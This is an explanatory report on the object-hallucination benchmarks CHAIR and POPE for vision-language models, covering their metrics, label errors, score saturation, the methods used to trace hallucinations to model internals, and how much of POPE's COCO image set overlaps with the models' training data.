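# Saturation and COCO training overlap in object-hallucination benchmarks

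## What do object-hallucination benchmarks measure, and what does tracing a mechanism require of them?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Object hallucination is an error in which the output describes an object as present in the image when it is not. Researchers mostly measure it with CHAIR, a score for free-form captions, and POPE, a set of yes/no questions about named objects. Both normally use photographs from COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes with human-written captions and labels for 80 object categories.

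Object-hallucination benchmarks were built to count errors and compare models. Some researchers also want to use them to find the parts of a model that cause a given hallucination, which is harder to do with the same photographs and labels.

### Inside a vision-language model

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch. The projector, which in some models is just a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the prompt as one sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a self-attention module, whose attention heads carry information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.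 After the last layer, the output head converts the final vector into a score (a logit) for each possible next word. For a yes/no question, the answer depends almost entirely on the logits for "yes" and "no" at one position.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in training these models. Developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, align the two on captioned images, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions and questions about particular images.

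### Free captions: CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in two variants, one per object mentioned and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

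To count hallucinated objects, the procedure splits a caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a synonym list, so that "player" counts as "person". A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The procedure then compares the result with a reference list of the objects in the image, which combines COCO's object labels with the objects named in human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because either one alone made the hallucination rate too high. People write "table" for coffee tables that have no "dining table" label, and their captions leave out much of a scene.

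One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. The caption mentions three COCO objects (the woman counts as a person), and one is absent, so CHAIR_i is 1/3 and CHAIR_s for this single caption is 1.

Current papers apply the same formulas to much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts for a detailed description and limits the output to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit with 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set.

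Prompt wording and caption length affect CHAIR scores considerably, and a model can do well by writing little. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA, an early open VLM, two instructions with nearly the same meaning, asking for a "short caption" and then a "brief description". With the second instruction, captions were about 40% longer on average, and the share containing a hallucination rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, another open model, wrote very short captions under both instructions and stayed below 4%.

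CHAIR does label individual words, which makes it attractive for tracing causes. *MetaToken* (2024) uses these labels, marking each true object in a caption 0 and each hallucinated one 1. But a word in mid-caption depends on the words before it as well as on the image. In the 2018 captions, hallucinated objects came on average at the sixth word of nine, and "sitting" often preceded a dining table that was not there. When Rohrbach and colleagues barred one captioning system from naming absent objects, the words after the barred one changed in 47.3% of cases. So one hallucination can lead to another, and a researcher who traces the second may be studying a consequence of the first.

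### Yes/no questions: POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks the model about objects directly instead of having it write a caption. Its questions follow one template, "Is there a chair in the image?", and the scorer only has to find "yes" or "no" in the reply.

To build POPE, Li and colleagues took 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set (val2014). Each image has at least three labelled objects according to Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who relabelled the benchmark in *RePOPE*, though the original paper gives the number as "more than 3". Three of the six questions about each image name objects in its labels, so the correct answer is "yes". The other three name COCO objects that are not in its labels, so the correct answer is "no".

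POPE has three splits, which differ only in how they pick the absent objects. The random rule picks any three. The popular rule picks the three most frequent COCO objects that the image lacks. The adversarial rule picks the three absent objects that most often occur together with the objects in the image. The last two rules are based on the observation that, on average, about half of the objects that VLMs of 2023 hallucinated in an image were among COCO's ten most frequent. The paper describes the popular rule in terms of the whole dataset, while the documentation of the code that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) released lists frequencies for the selected COCO images.

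Sayera, Ghosh and colleagues apply all three rules to one image in their class slides on the POPE paper. The image's labels include a person, a bicycle and a bus.

| Split | Objects in the "yes" questions | Objects in the "no" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | person, bicycle, bus | sheep, broccoli, tennis racket |
| Popular | person, bicycle, bus | dining table, chair, cup |
| Adversarial | person, bicycle, bus | dining table, motorcycle, truck |

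A truck is more likely than broccoli to appear next to a bus, so a model that relies on which objects usually appear together could answer "yes" to a question about a truck while hardly using the image. POPE's three splits share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, and each also has 1,500 "no" questions. POPE therefore contains at most 6,000 different questions, although a full run produces 9,000 answers.

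The metrics use four counts. A true positive (TP) is a correct "yes", and a true negative (TN) is a correct "no". A false positive (FP) is a "yes" about an absent object, which is the hallucination, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about an object that is present.

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

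$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of questions about absent objects that the model gets right. It is the only one of the five that depends on the "no" questions alone. POPE's main metric is F1, which mixes hallucinated objects with overlooked ones, and this can hide a lot. The counts that Neuhaus and Hein give for two open models on the adversarial split, with POPE's original labels, make the point:

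| Model | FP | FN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 78 | 340 | 86.1% | 93.7% | 77.3% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 506 | 61 | 81.1% | 74.0% | 95.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% |

The F1 scores are 1.2 points apart, yet one model hallucinated more than six times as often as the other.

F1 can also be misleadingly high. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a recall of 100%, a TNR of zero and an F1 of 66.7%, and MultiModal-GPT did this on two of the splits in 2023. This weakens the argument that POPE is reliable because its scores change little when the question is reworded, since a model that always gives the same answer will have a stable F1 under almost any wording. Li and colleagues reworded the question in four ways for LLaVA and found that F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78, against 3.22 for CHAIR_i under four caption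 prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main test, and its four F1 scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, close to what it would have scored by always answering "yes".

The results for InstructBLIP, the best VLM in that comparison, are better evidence that the three rules work as intended. Its recall was 93% to 94% on every split, while its TNR, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, fell from about 84% on the random split to 69% on the popular and 55% on the adversarial one. Models' answers also agreed fairly well with their captions. Of the 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 denied, only 5 appeared in its captions, and it confirmed 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned. That check covered only two models, both from 2023, but it gives some reason to think that questions and captions reveal related errors.

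### How researchers trace a mechanism

Rohrbach and colleagues already studied why models hallucinate, working from the models' outputs. They trained one model to predict object words from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which of the two a captioning system's errors resembled. In the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the fork was hallucinated, and the words-only model ranked "fork" first. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that resembled the words-only model's predictions. Mechanism tracing looks for the cause inside the model, by reading or altering its activations, the vectors that its parts compute while it runs.

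A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. For an activation vector *h* it computes *w·h + b*, and the sign of the result predicts, for example, whether the image contains a chair. If the probe is right on new images where the VLM wrongly answers "yes", the information was available at that layer and the later layers used it poorly. If the probe is also wrong, the vision encoder may have missed the evidence, or the layer may hold it in a form that no linear classifier can detect. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) notes that probing results depend on the design of the probe and can come from spurious correlations. On COCO images, for example, a probe for chairs could do well by detecting dining tables, because the two often appear together.

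The logit lens is a way to read a model's intermediate layers without training anything. The researcher feeds an activation from the middle of the model straight to the output head and looks at which words score highest. Repeating this at every layer shows how the answer develops, and a hallucination might show up as "no" scoring highest at some layers before "yes" does at later ones. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on LLaVA with a question about an action, the attention modules gave cue words such as "woman" and "ski", while the MLPs gave "yes" or "no". The output head was trained on the last layer only, so a jumble of words at an early layer does not prove that the layer contains nothing relevant.

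Probes and the logit lens leave open whether the model uses what they find. Activation patching tests this directly. The researcher runs the model on one question with a clean image and stores the activations, then runs it on the same question with an altered image. On a further run with the altered image, they overwrite the activations of one module with the stored clean ones and let the remaining layers carry on as usual. The effect of the module is

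$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}$$

where ℓ is the logit of the answer that is correct for the clean image. A large positive value, averaged over many questions, marks a module that carries something the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly for the clean image and differently for the altered one. This is a sensible filter for studying how a model registers an object, but it does not select hallucinations. If the edit replaces the object in question and the model switches from "yes" to "no", the model is right both times. To trace a hallucination by patching, a researcher needs a run with a wrong "yes" and a comparable run with a correct "no".

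Ablation removes part of a model to see how the model behaves without it. Wang and colleagues replace the output of one attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, then measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. They do this separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. "Positive" heads are those whose removal most lowers this probability on the first group, and "negative" heads are those whose removal most raises it on the second. Removing the top ten negative heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy on their questions, which use images from the GQA dataset, from 84.7% to 88.5%. Removing ten positive heads lowered it to 82.3%, and removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. They chose the heads and measured accuracy on the same pool of questions, which somewhat inflates the result. Still, a related intervention that scales heads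 up or down kept most of its gain when the heads were chosen using a fifth of the pool.

### What these methods need from a test set

Finding negative heads requires wrong answers, and good models give few of them. LLaVA was right on more than 90% of the 4,902 object questions in the *V-SEAM* sample, which leaves fewer than 500 errors to average over. PaliGemma-3B's 78 false positives on adversarial POPE come to about one per COCO category. That might be enough to look for a cause common to all of them, but it is far too few to learn whether hallucinated trucks and chairs have the same cause, let alone to hold some failures back for testing the explanation. The failures must also occur on ordinary inputs, so answers that a researcher has flipped by damaging the image don't count.

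Tracing a mechanism also requires comparing each failure with a similar success. For a wrong "yes" to a question about a truck, a good match is a correct "no" to the same question about a similar street scene. A correct "no" about broccoli in a kitchen is a poor match because the scene, the object and the wording of the question all differ, and any of these could explain a difference in the activations. POPE contains good pairs only by chance, because the three "no" questions about an image in any one split name three different objects.

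Label errors do more harm when tracing a mechanism than when computing an average score. Suppose the annotators missed a person behind a pane of glass and the model answers "yes". POPE counts this as a hallucination, so a researcher looking for its cause would be studying a correct answer. Neuhaus and Hein found label errors like this in POPE. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, these mislabeled cases make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

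A researcher tracing a mechanism must also know how the test images relate to the model's training data. Li and colleagues observe that most visual instruction data at the time was built on COCO. If a model trained on a photograph and its caption, a component that seems to detect the objects in that photograph may instead be retrieving the memorized caption. Rohrbach and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2018, when they tested four captioning systems on a split of COCO whose test captions contained pairs of objects that never occurred together in the training captions. Three of the systems hallucinated more than on the usual test images; one of them, TopDown, rose from 8.4% of captions to 11.3%. The fourth, Neural Baby Talk, fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had had access to images from the new split during training, so Rohrbach and colleagues warned that the comparison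 was not completely fair.

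## How close are vision-language models to the ceiling of POPE?

The best open VLMs score around 90% on POPE, and that figure has barely moved since the end of 2024. Much of the missing 10% is due to the COCO labels behind the questions, some of which are wrong and others debatable. Someone who looked carefully at all 500 photographs and answered every question correctly would therefore also score around 90%.

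### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The models that Li and colleagues tested when they introduced POPE in 2023 had plenty of room for improvement. The table gives F1 scores (in %) for three of those models and for three newer ones, out of 17 that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025. All the scores use POPE's original labels.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
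| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 91.6 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| Ovis2-8B | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 94.7 | 89.6 | 85.9 | 90.1 |

Ovis2-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, beats InstructBLIP by only 2.4 points on the random split, but by 6.6 on the popular split and 9.8 on the adversarial split. All of this gain comes from questions whose correct answer is "no". Ovis2-8B rejects 91% of the adversarial objects, compared with 55% for InstructBLIP, but it confirms fewer of the labelled objects (86% against 93%).

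The plateau is easiest to see in *InternVL3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, because it gives POPE scores for seven sizes. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scores 90.7, the 8-billion version 91.1 and the 78-billion version 90.3. On HallusionBench, a broader test that includes visual illusions, charts and edited images, scores rise from 41.4 for the smallest model to 59.1 for the largest. The largest model is therefore better at some of what people call hallucination tests, though its POPE score is no higher than the smallest model's. POPE scores have also flattened across generations. At 8 billion parameters, InternVL2 scored 86.9, InternVL2.5 scored 90.6 and InternVL3 scored 91.1.

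The same report gives GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship, a POPE score of 86.9, nearly four points below the smallest InternVL3. On HallusionBench, GPT-4o leads that small model 55.0 to 41.4. It seems more plausible that POPE, at this level, partly measures how closely a model's use of labels such as "bear" or "dining table" matches that of COCO's annotators than that the small model is better at identifying what is in a photograph.

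The evidence is thinner for newer models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers' own report on one of the leading open model families, tests hallucination with HallusionBench and omits POPE from its main comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, the *object hallucination* page lists an accuracy of 90.51% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest version. Another Wizwand page, *Object Hallucination Detection on POPE (test)*, lists scores from April 2026 of 88.6 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 87.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version, under the vague heading "Final Performance Score". These numbers are second-hand and deserve some caution, but they fit the pattern, since a model with over a hundred times as many parameters gains two or three points at most.

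### The highest score the labels allow

Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE by having two people recheck every image and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or borderline. They found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve something that resembles the object or belongs with it. A scooter counts as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to miss, such as chairs hidden behind a tennis player or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depends on what the word means, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear or an airport vehicle is a car. COCO's annotators settled these cases inconsistently, so no rule a model could learn would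 get them all right.

These percentages are enough to work out what a faultless observer would score on the original labels. The observer loses every question with a wrong label. The ambiguous ones could go either way, which gives a range. Since half the questions are "yes" and half are "no",

$$\text{accuracy}_{\min} = \frac{0.769 + 0.940}{2} \approx 85.5\%$$

$$\text{accuracy}_{\max} = \frac{(0.769+0.138) + (0.940+0.043)}{2} = 94.5\%$$

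Here 0.769 and 0.940 are the shares of "yes" and "no" labels that the relabelling confirmed. An observer would score 94.5% by matching the annotators' choice on every ambiguous question and 85.5% by getting all of them wrong. More realistic observers score between these extremes. One who answers "yes" to every ambiguous question scores about 92.4%, one who answers "no" to all of them scores 87.6%, and one who agrees with COCO on half of them scores 90.0%. The equivalent range for F1 is roughly 84% to 94%.

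The calculation can also be done for each split, since the splits have different error rates in their "no" labels. The last column shows the highest accuracy among Neuhaus and Hein's 17 models.

| Split | Lowest | Agrees with COCO on half the ambiguous cases | Highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Popular | 85.0% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.7% | 89.0% | 94.3% | 88.6% |

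Published scores of 88% to 91% therefore fall well inside the range for an observer who makes no mistakes. The original labels can't reliably measure further improvement, because a better model's score could rise or fall depending on how it answered questions involving teddy bears.

A model can match a faultless observer's score and still make mistakes, because the two can lose points on different questions. The recall figures are clear evidence of this. A faultless observer can confirm at most 90.7% of the objects that POPE marks as present, since the other 9.3% aren't there. Five of the 17 models exceed this limit. InternVL2.5-26B confirms 1,402 of the 1,500 objects, while a faultless observer could confirm about 1,360 at most, so at least 40 of its "correct" answers must be hallucinations that match a wrong label. For InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, the same model with additional preference training,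 the number is close to 80. Such a model may be confusing scooters with motorcycles for the same reason the annotators did, or it may have learned COCO's labels during training. POPE scores alone can't distinguish the two.

### What happens to the ranking under corrected labels

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions to make RePOPE. Most models score higher on it, but some gain far more than others. The table shows each model's mean F1 over the three splits, with its rank among the 17 models in brackets, and the share of the original questions it answers with "yes".

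| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 43.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 45.5% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 41.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 54.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | 52.2% |
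| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% (11) | 88.2% (17) | 58.3% |

The last column explains most of the change in ranking. Wrong labels are far more common among questions labeled "yes", so the original benchmark inflates the scores of models that answer "yes" too readily. After the correction, the object is present in the image for only about 43% of the remaining questions. Models that answer "yes" more than half the time lose their advantage, and models that answer "yes" less often, such as InternVL2.5-78B, move well up the table.

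Most of the objects that the cautious models "missed" were not clearly in the images. Ovis2-8B has 210 false negatives on the original labels and 50 on the corrected random split, so at least 160 of the 210 involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

RePOPE is a better guide to how much room is left, because a faultless observer would by definition score 100% on it. The best mean accuracy is 94.9%, so about five points remain. But nine of the 17 models average above 90% on both recall and TNR, and Neuhaus and Hein think their correction does little about saturation. They recommend using POPE alongside harder tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar format but more difficult absent objects. RePOPE's labels rest on the judgement of two people, and its "yes" and "no" questions are no longer equal in number, so its accuracy figures should be read with some care. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a later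 paper on reducing object hallucination, nevertheless uses the corrected labels for the COCO part of POPE.

### How many false positives are left

The correction also changes the number of false positives to trace, shown below for four models. Each split has 1,500 "no" questions with the original labels and about 1,500 to 1,600 with the corrected ones.

| Model | Random, original → corrected | Popular, original → corrected | Adversarial, original → corrected |
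|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 11 → 34 | 49 → 54 | 78 → 71 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 33 | 68 → 62 | 112 → 85 |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 → 45 | 74 → 73 | 132 → 114 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 → 111 | 229 → 216 | 361 → 317 |

On the random split, RePOPE's relabelling nearly doubles the false positives of most of the 17 models, even though the correction mostly helps the models. The extra false positives come from about 140 questions that POPE marked "yes" although the object isn't in the image, which RePOPE changes to "no". Most of these questions involve something that looks like the object or goes with it, and the models often get them wrong. The original random "no" questions are mostly very easy, such as whether there is broccoli in a street scene, and the relabelling removes or flips only about 25 of them. The moved questions therefore account for around half of all the errors on that split.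 Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the original "no" questions of the random split are saturated.

The adversarial split gains the same 140 questions but loses about as many. Around 33 of its "no" labels were wrong and 110 were ambiguous, as one would expect, because the rule for choosing "absent" objects favours those that usually appear in such scenes. Models had given many false positives on the questions it loses, so the total number of false positives falls slightly.

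The published counts also limit how many of the original adversarial errors can be real. Ovis2-8B has 45 false positives on the corrected random split. At most 22 of them can come from the original "no" questions, so at least 23 come from questions relabeled from "yes" to "no". All three splits share the same original "yes" questions, so these errors are also among the 114 false positives on the corrected adversarial split. That leaves at most 91 from the original adversarial "no" questions, compared with 132 before the correction. At least 41 of those 132 apparent hallucinations (31%) were therefore correct or debatable answers.

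By the same argument, at most 64 of InternVL2.5-78B's 112 adversarial errors remain, a loss of at least 43%, and at most 48 of PaliGemma-3B's 78 remain, a loss of at least 38%. The moved questions partly offset this loss by adding real hallucinations about objects that closely resemble something in the picture, which the original benchmark counts as correct answers.

Even so, a strong model makes only a few dozen to about a hundred genuine errors per split. These errors can't simply be added across splits, because the popular and adversarial rules sometimes pick the same object for the same image.

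### How precise is a POPE score?

Each score also has a sampling error, since the 500 photographs are a small sample of the possible ones. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions needs an extra factor here, because the six questions about an image aren't independent. A dark or cluttered photograph could cause several errors at once. With *m* questions per image and a correlation ρ between errors on the same image,

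$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

For one split, *n* is 3,000 and *m* is 6. At 90% accuracy and with no correlation (ρ = 0), the standard error is 0.55 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. A modest correlation of ρ = 0.1 widens the interval to ±1.3 points, and ρ = 0.3 widens it to ±1.7. Estimating ρ would require question-by-question results, and its value probably differs between models.

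Averaging the three splits reduces uncertainty less than the total number of questions would suggest, because the same 1,500 "yes" questions appear three times and repeating a question adds no information. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction in VLMs, gives the usual total of 9,000 questions, which would mean an interval of ±0.6 points if they were all different. For a model with the recall and TNR of Ovis2-8B, the interval is about ±0.9 points before any allowance for correlation.

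Eight of the 17 models have a mean F1 between 89.3% and 90.1% on the original labels, so their order is close to meaningless. Comparing two models on identical questions is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the two is right on 240 of the 3,000 questions in a split, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, again ignoring correlation. A lead of two points would then be fairly convincing, and a lead of one point borderline. The large moves in the corrected ranking, such as InternVL2.5-78B overtaking InternVL2.5-26B to finish almost three points ahead, are harder to attribute to chance.

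POPE scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the same model can score differently depending on how people run the test. *InternVL3* lists 90.7 for InternVL2.5-38B, whereas Neuhaus and Hein measured a mean F1 of 86.9% and an accuracy of 87.7%. That gap of three or four points is as large as the gap between most of the models in the comparison. For InternVL2.5-78B, the figures are 90.8 against 88.7% and 89.4%. Differences in prompt wording, image resolution or how the scorer reads the answer could explain these gaps.

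### Where there is still room

A model can be at the ceiling for one kind of error, missed objects or hallucinated ones, and far from it for the other. If training raises the logit of "yes" for all questions, the model will miss fewer objects and hallucinate more, even if its perception hasn't changed. InternVL2.5-26B and its MPO version seem to be an example. With the original labels, recall rose from 93.5% to 95.9% after the additional training, while adversarial false positives rose from 361 to 506. On the corrected adversarial split, the MPO version misses only 3 of 1,187 objects but answers "yes" for 464 of 1,497 absent ones, a TNR of 69%.

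Some recent models still produce hundreds of genuine false positives on POPE, so in that sense the benchmark isn't exhausted. Someone who needs many failures can choose a model that readily answers "yes". But a large share of those failures may come from a general bias towards "yes", which would reveal little about why a model reports a truck in one street and not in another.

Older models still have room to improve on POPE, and much of the work on reducing hallucination uses them. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports an accuracy of 87.9% and an F1 of 87.35% for LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, in the random setting, where the best of Neuhaus and Hein's models reaches 94.7% on both measures. These results are only roughly comparable because that paper uses a larger version of POPE, which adds questions from two other datasets. *SAKED* (2026) proposes a new way of choosing a VLM's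 output words to reduce hallucination, and its best F1 averaged over the three splits is 84.95%. Ovis2-1B, with about a billion parameters, gets 88.8% without any such method. A technique can still make real progress on POPE in 2026 if it starts from a weak enough model, but those gains are little evidence that it would help a strong one.

THRONE, a 2024 benchmark, distinguishes "Type I" hallucinations, which occur in open-ended text such as captions, from "Type II", which occur in answers to specific questions. POPE only measures the second type. Li and colleagues' comparison of models' answers with their captions suggests that both types tend to involve the same objects. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, which made it even more consistent than MiniGPT-4. If that still holds, a model would usually also give a wrong "yes" when asked about an object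 it hallucinates in a caption. But POPE asks about only a few absent objects per image, so it can easily miss the one that the model would hallucinate in a caption.

A model can hallucinate much more often in its captions than in its answers to yes/no questions, or much less often. InstructBLIP's eight-word captions seldom contained a hallucination, yet it answered yes to about 45% of the adversarial questions about absent objects. A model that writes eight words can mention only the obvious objects, but in POPE it can't choose the objects. Long descriptions make hallucination more likely, because the model has to keep finding more things to mention.

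Caption evidence for recent models is sparse. Wizwand's *Object Hallucination Evaluation on MSCOCO (test)* has entries from February 2026 in which 8.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions still contain a hallucinated object, down from 20.8% for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (CHAIR_i) fell only from 5.36% to 4.62%. The newer model most likely names fewer objects per caption, although its errors could instead be concentrated in fewer captions. The listing doesn't give caption lengths, which would help to settle this.

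*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, notes that no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard and that researchers usually report both CHAIR and POPE. Reporting both seems sensible, since CHAIR still detects errors in models that are near the ceiling on POPE.

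## How many of POPE's images were in the models' training data?

POPE's 500 photographs come from COCO's 2014 validation set. In 2017 COCO's organisers moved most of that set into a new training set, which many developers download, so about 438 of the 500 should now be in it. The number a model trained on varies, because some recipes use only part of the training set and some get the same photographs from other datasets. By a rough estimate, LLaVA-1.5 trained on 200 to 240 of POPE's photographs, and ShareGPT4V, a model with a similar design, trained on about 438.

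### Two divisions of the same photographs

The 2014 release has 82,783 training and 40,504 validation images, according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset. For 2017, the organisers' own challenge page, from COCO (2017), notes that the training and validation sets "are arranged differently" but gives no sizes. Voxel51's *coco 2017*, part of the documentation for a dataset tool, lists 118,287 and 5,000 images and adds that both versions use the same photographs. The totals match:

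$$82{,}783 + 40{,}504 = 118{,}287 + 5{,}000 = 123{,}287$$

Only 5,000 of these images are outside the 2017 training set (train2017). Even if all 5,000 came from val2014, at least 35,504 of val2014's 40,504 images (87.7%) must be in train2017.

The true number is very probably this minimum. People who trained object detectors had long used most of val2014 for training. *AP-Loss for Accurate One-Stage Object Detection* (2020) still follows that custom, training on 80,000 training images plus 35,000 validation images and testing on the other 5,000, known as minival. Japanese slides on Speaker Deck split the 40,504 val2014 images the same way, into 35,504 and 5,000, and then present the 2017 division, with its 5,000 validation images, as a response to feedback. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) write in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* that val2014 is included in train2017. All of val2014 could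 be in train2017 only if the 5,000 validation images in the 2017 division had all come from the 2014 training set, which the minival custom makes unlikely.

If val2017 lies wholly inside val2014, the expected number of POPE images in train2017 is

$$500 \times \frac{35{,}504}{40{,}504} \approx 438$$

Li, Du and colleagues picked POPE's images at random, so the actual number could differ a little from the estimate. The standard deviation is about 7, which gives a 95% range of roughly 424 to 453. The researchers considered only images with several labelled objects, but that would shift the estimate only if such images were unusually common or rare in val2017.

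Nobody seems to have published the exact count. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication study that had to merge the 2014 and 2017 versions of COCO, confirms that image numbers are consistent between them. The copy of POPE on Hugging Face keeps the original file names, such as COCO_val2014_000000310196, so a few lines of code could take the numbers from the 500 names and look them up in the train2017 annotation file.

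People who train captioning models often divide the 2014 images differently. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a division that uses 5,000 val2014 images for validation and 5,000 for testing. Some researchers add the remaining 30,504 to the training set. The overlap with POPE therefore depends on which division a developer used.

| Training images | Total | From val2014 | Expected POPE images |
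|---|---|---|---|
| train2014 | 82,783 | 0 | 0 |
| Captioning split with the leftover images | 113,287 | 30,504 (75.3%) | 377 |
| train2017 | 118,287 | 35,504 (87.7%) | 438 |

If a developer also trained on all of val2014, the training data would include all 500 POPE images. This can easily happen with VQAv2, a large set of questions about COCO photographs. Its validation questions cover val2014, and some developers also train on them before submitting to the test server.

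### What the instruction mixtures contain

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, POPEv2, from 500 random train2017 images. They treat these as images that LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and the other models they tested were trained on, because developers widely use train2017 for pretraining and instruction tuning. But about 30% of train2017 consists of former validation images, which would be about 150 of the 500. Developers can download the whole train2017 folder without training on those images.

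LLaVA-1.5 is a good case to check because its developers released the full instruction mixture of about 665,000 examples. They tell users to download COCO's train2017 folder, but most of the examples that use this folder seem to need only photographs already in train2014.

The best-known part of the mixture is LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which contains conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions that GPT-4 wrote from the captions and object boxes of COCO images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) describes the dataset's images as coming from COCO2014 but does not name the split. LLaVA's developers also made a small test set, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), and the copy on Hugging Face has val2014 file names. They probably would not have chosen val2014 for the test if they had also trained on it, which is indirect evidence that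 LLaVA-Instruct-150K uses only train2014 images. Matching the image numbers would confirm whether it does.

LLaVA-1.5's training data has about 83,000 VQAv2 entries, which is consistent with the 82,783 train2014 images that the official VQAv2 training questions cover. OK-VQA's training questions and the RefCOCO datasets, where each phrase refers to one object in an image, also use train2014 images. None of this data should include POPE's images.

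A-OKVQA and Visual Genome probably contain some POPE images. A-OKVQA asks questions that need outside knowledge. Its splits follow COCO's 2017 split, so its training images can include photographs that were in val2014. It has about 17,000 training questions, nearly all about different images. If those images are spread evenly over train2017, about 60 of the questions are about POPE images.

Visual Genome is a collection of about 108,000 densely annotated photographs, of which roughly 51,000 are also in COCO. If those 51,000 are spread evenly over COCO's 2014 training and validation images, then

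$$500 \times \frac{51{,}000}{123{,}287} \approx 207$$

of POPE's photographs are in Visual Genome too. LLaVA-1.5 uses about 86,000 Visual Genome images directly and gets another 72,000, many of them the same, through GQA, a question set built on Visual Genome.

| Part of LLaVA-1.5's mixture | COCO images it can contain | Expected POPE images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct-150K | probably train2014 only | probably 0 |
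| VQAv2, OK-VQA, RefCOCO | train2014 | 0 |
| A-OKVQA | train2017 | about 60 |
| Visual Genome | about half of its images, from both 2014 splits | about 165 |
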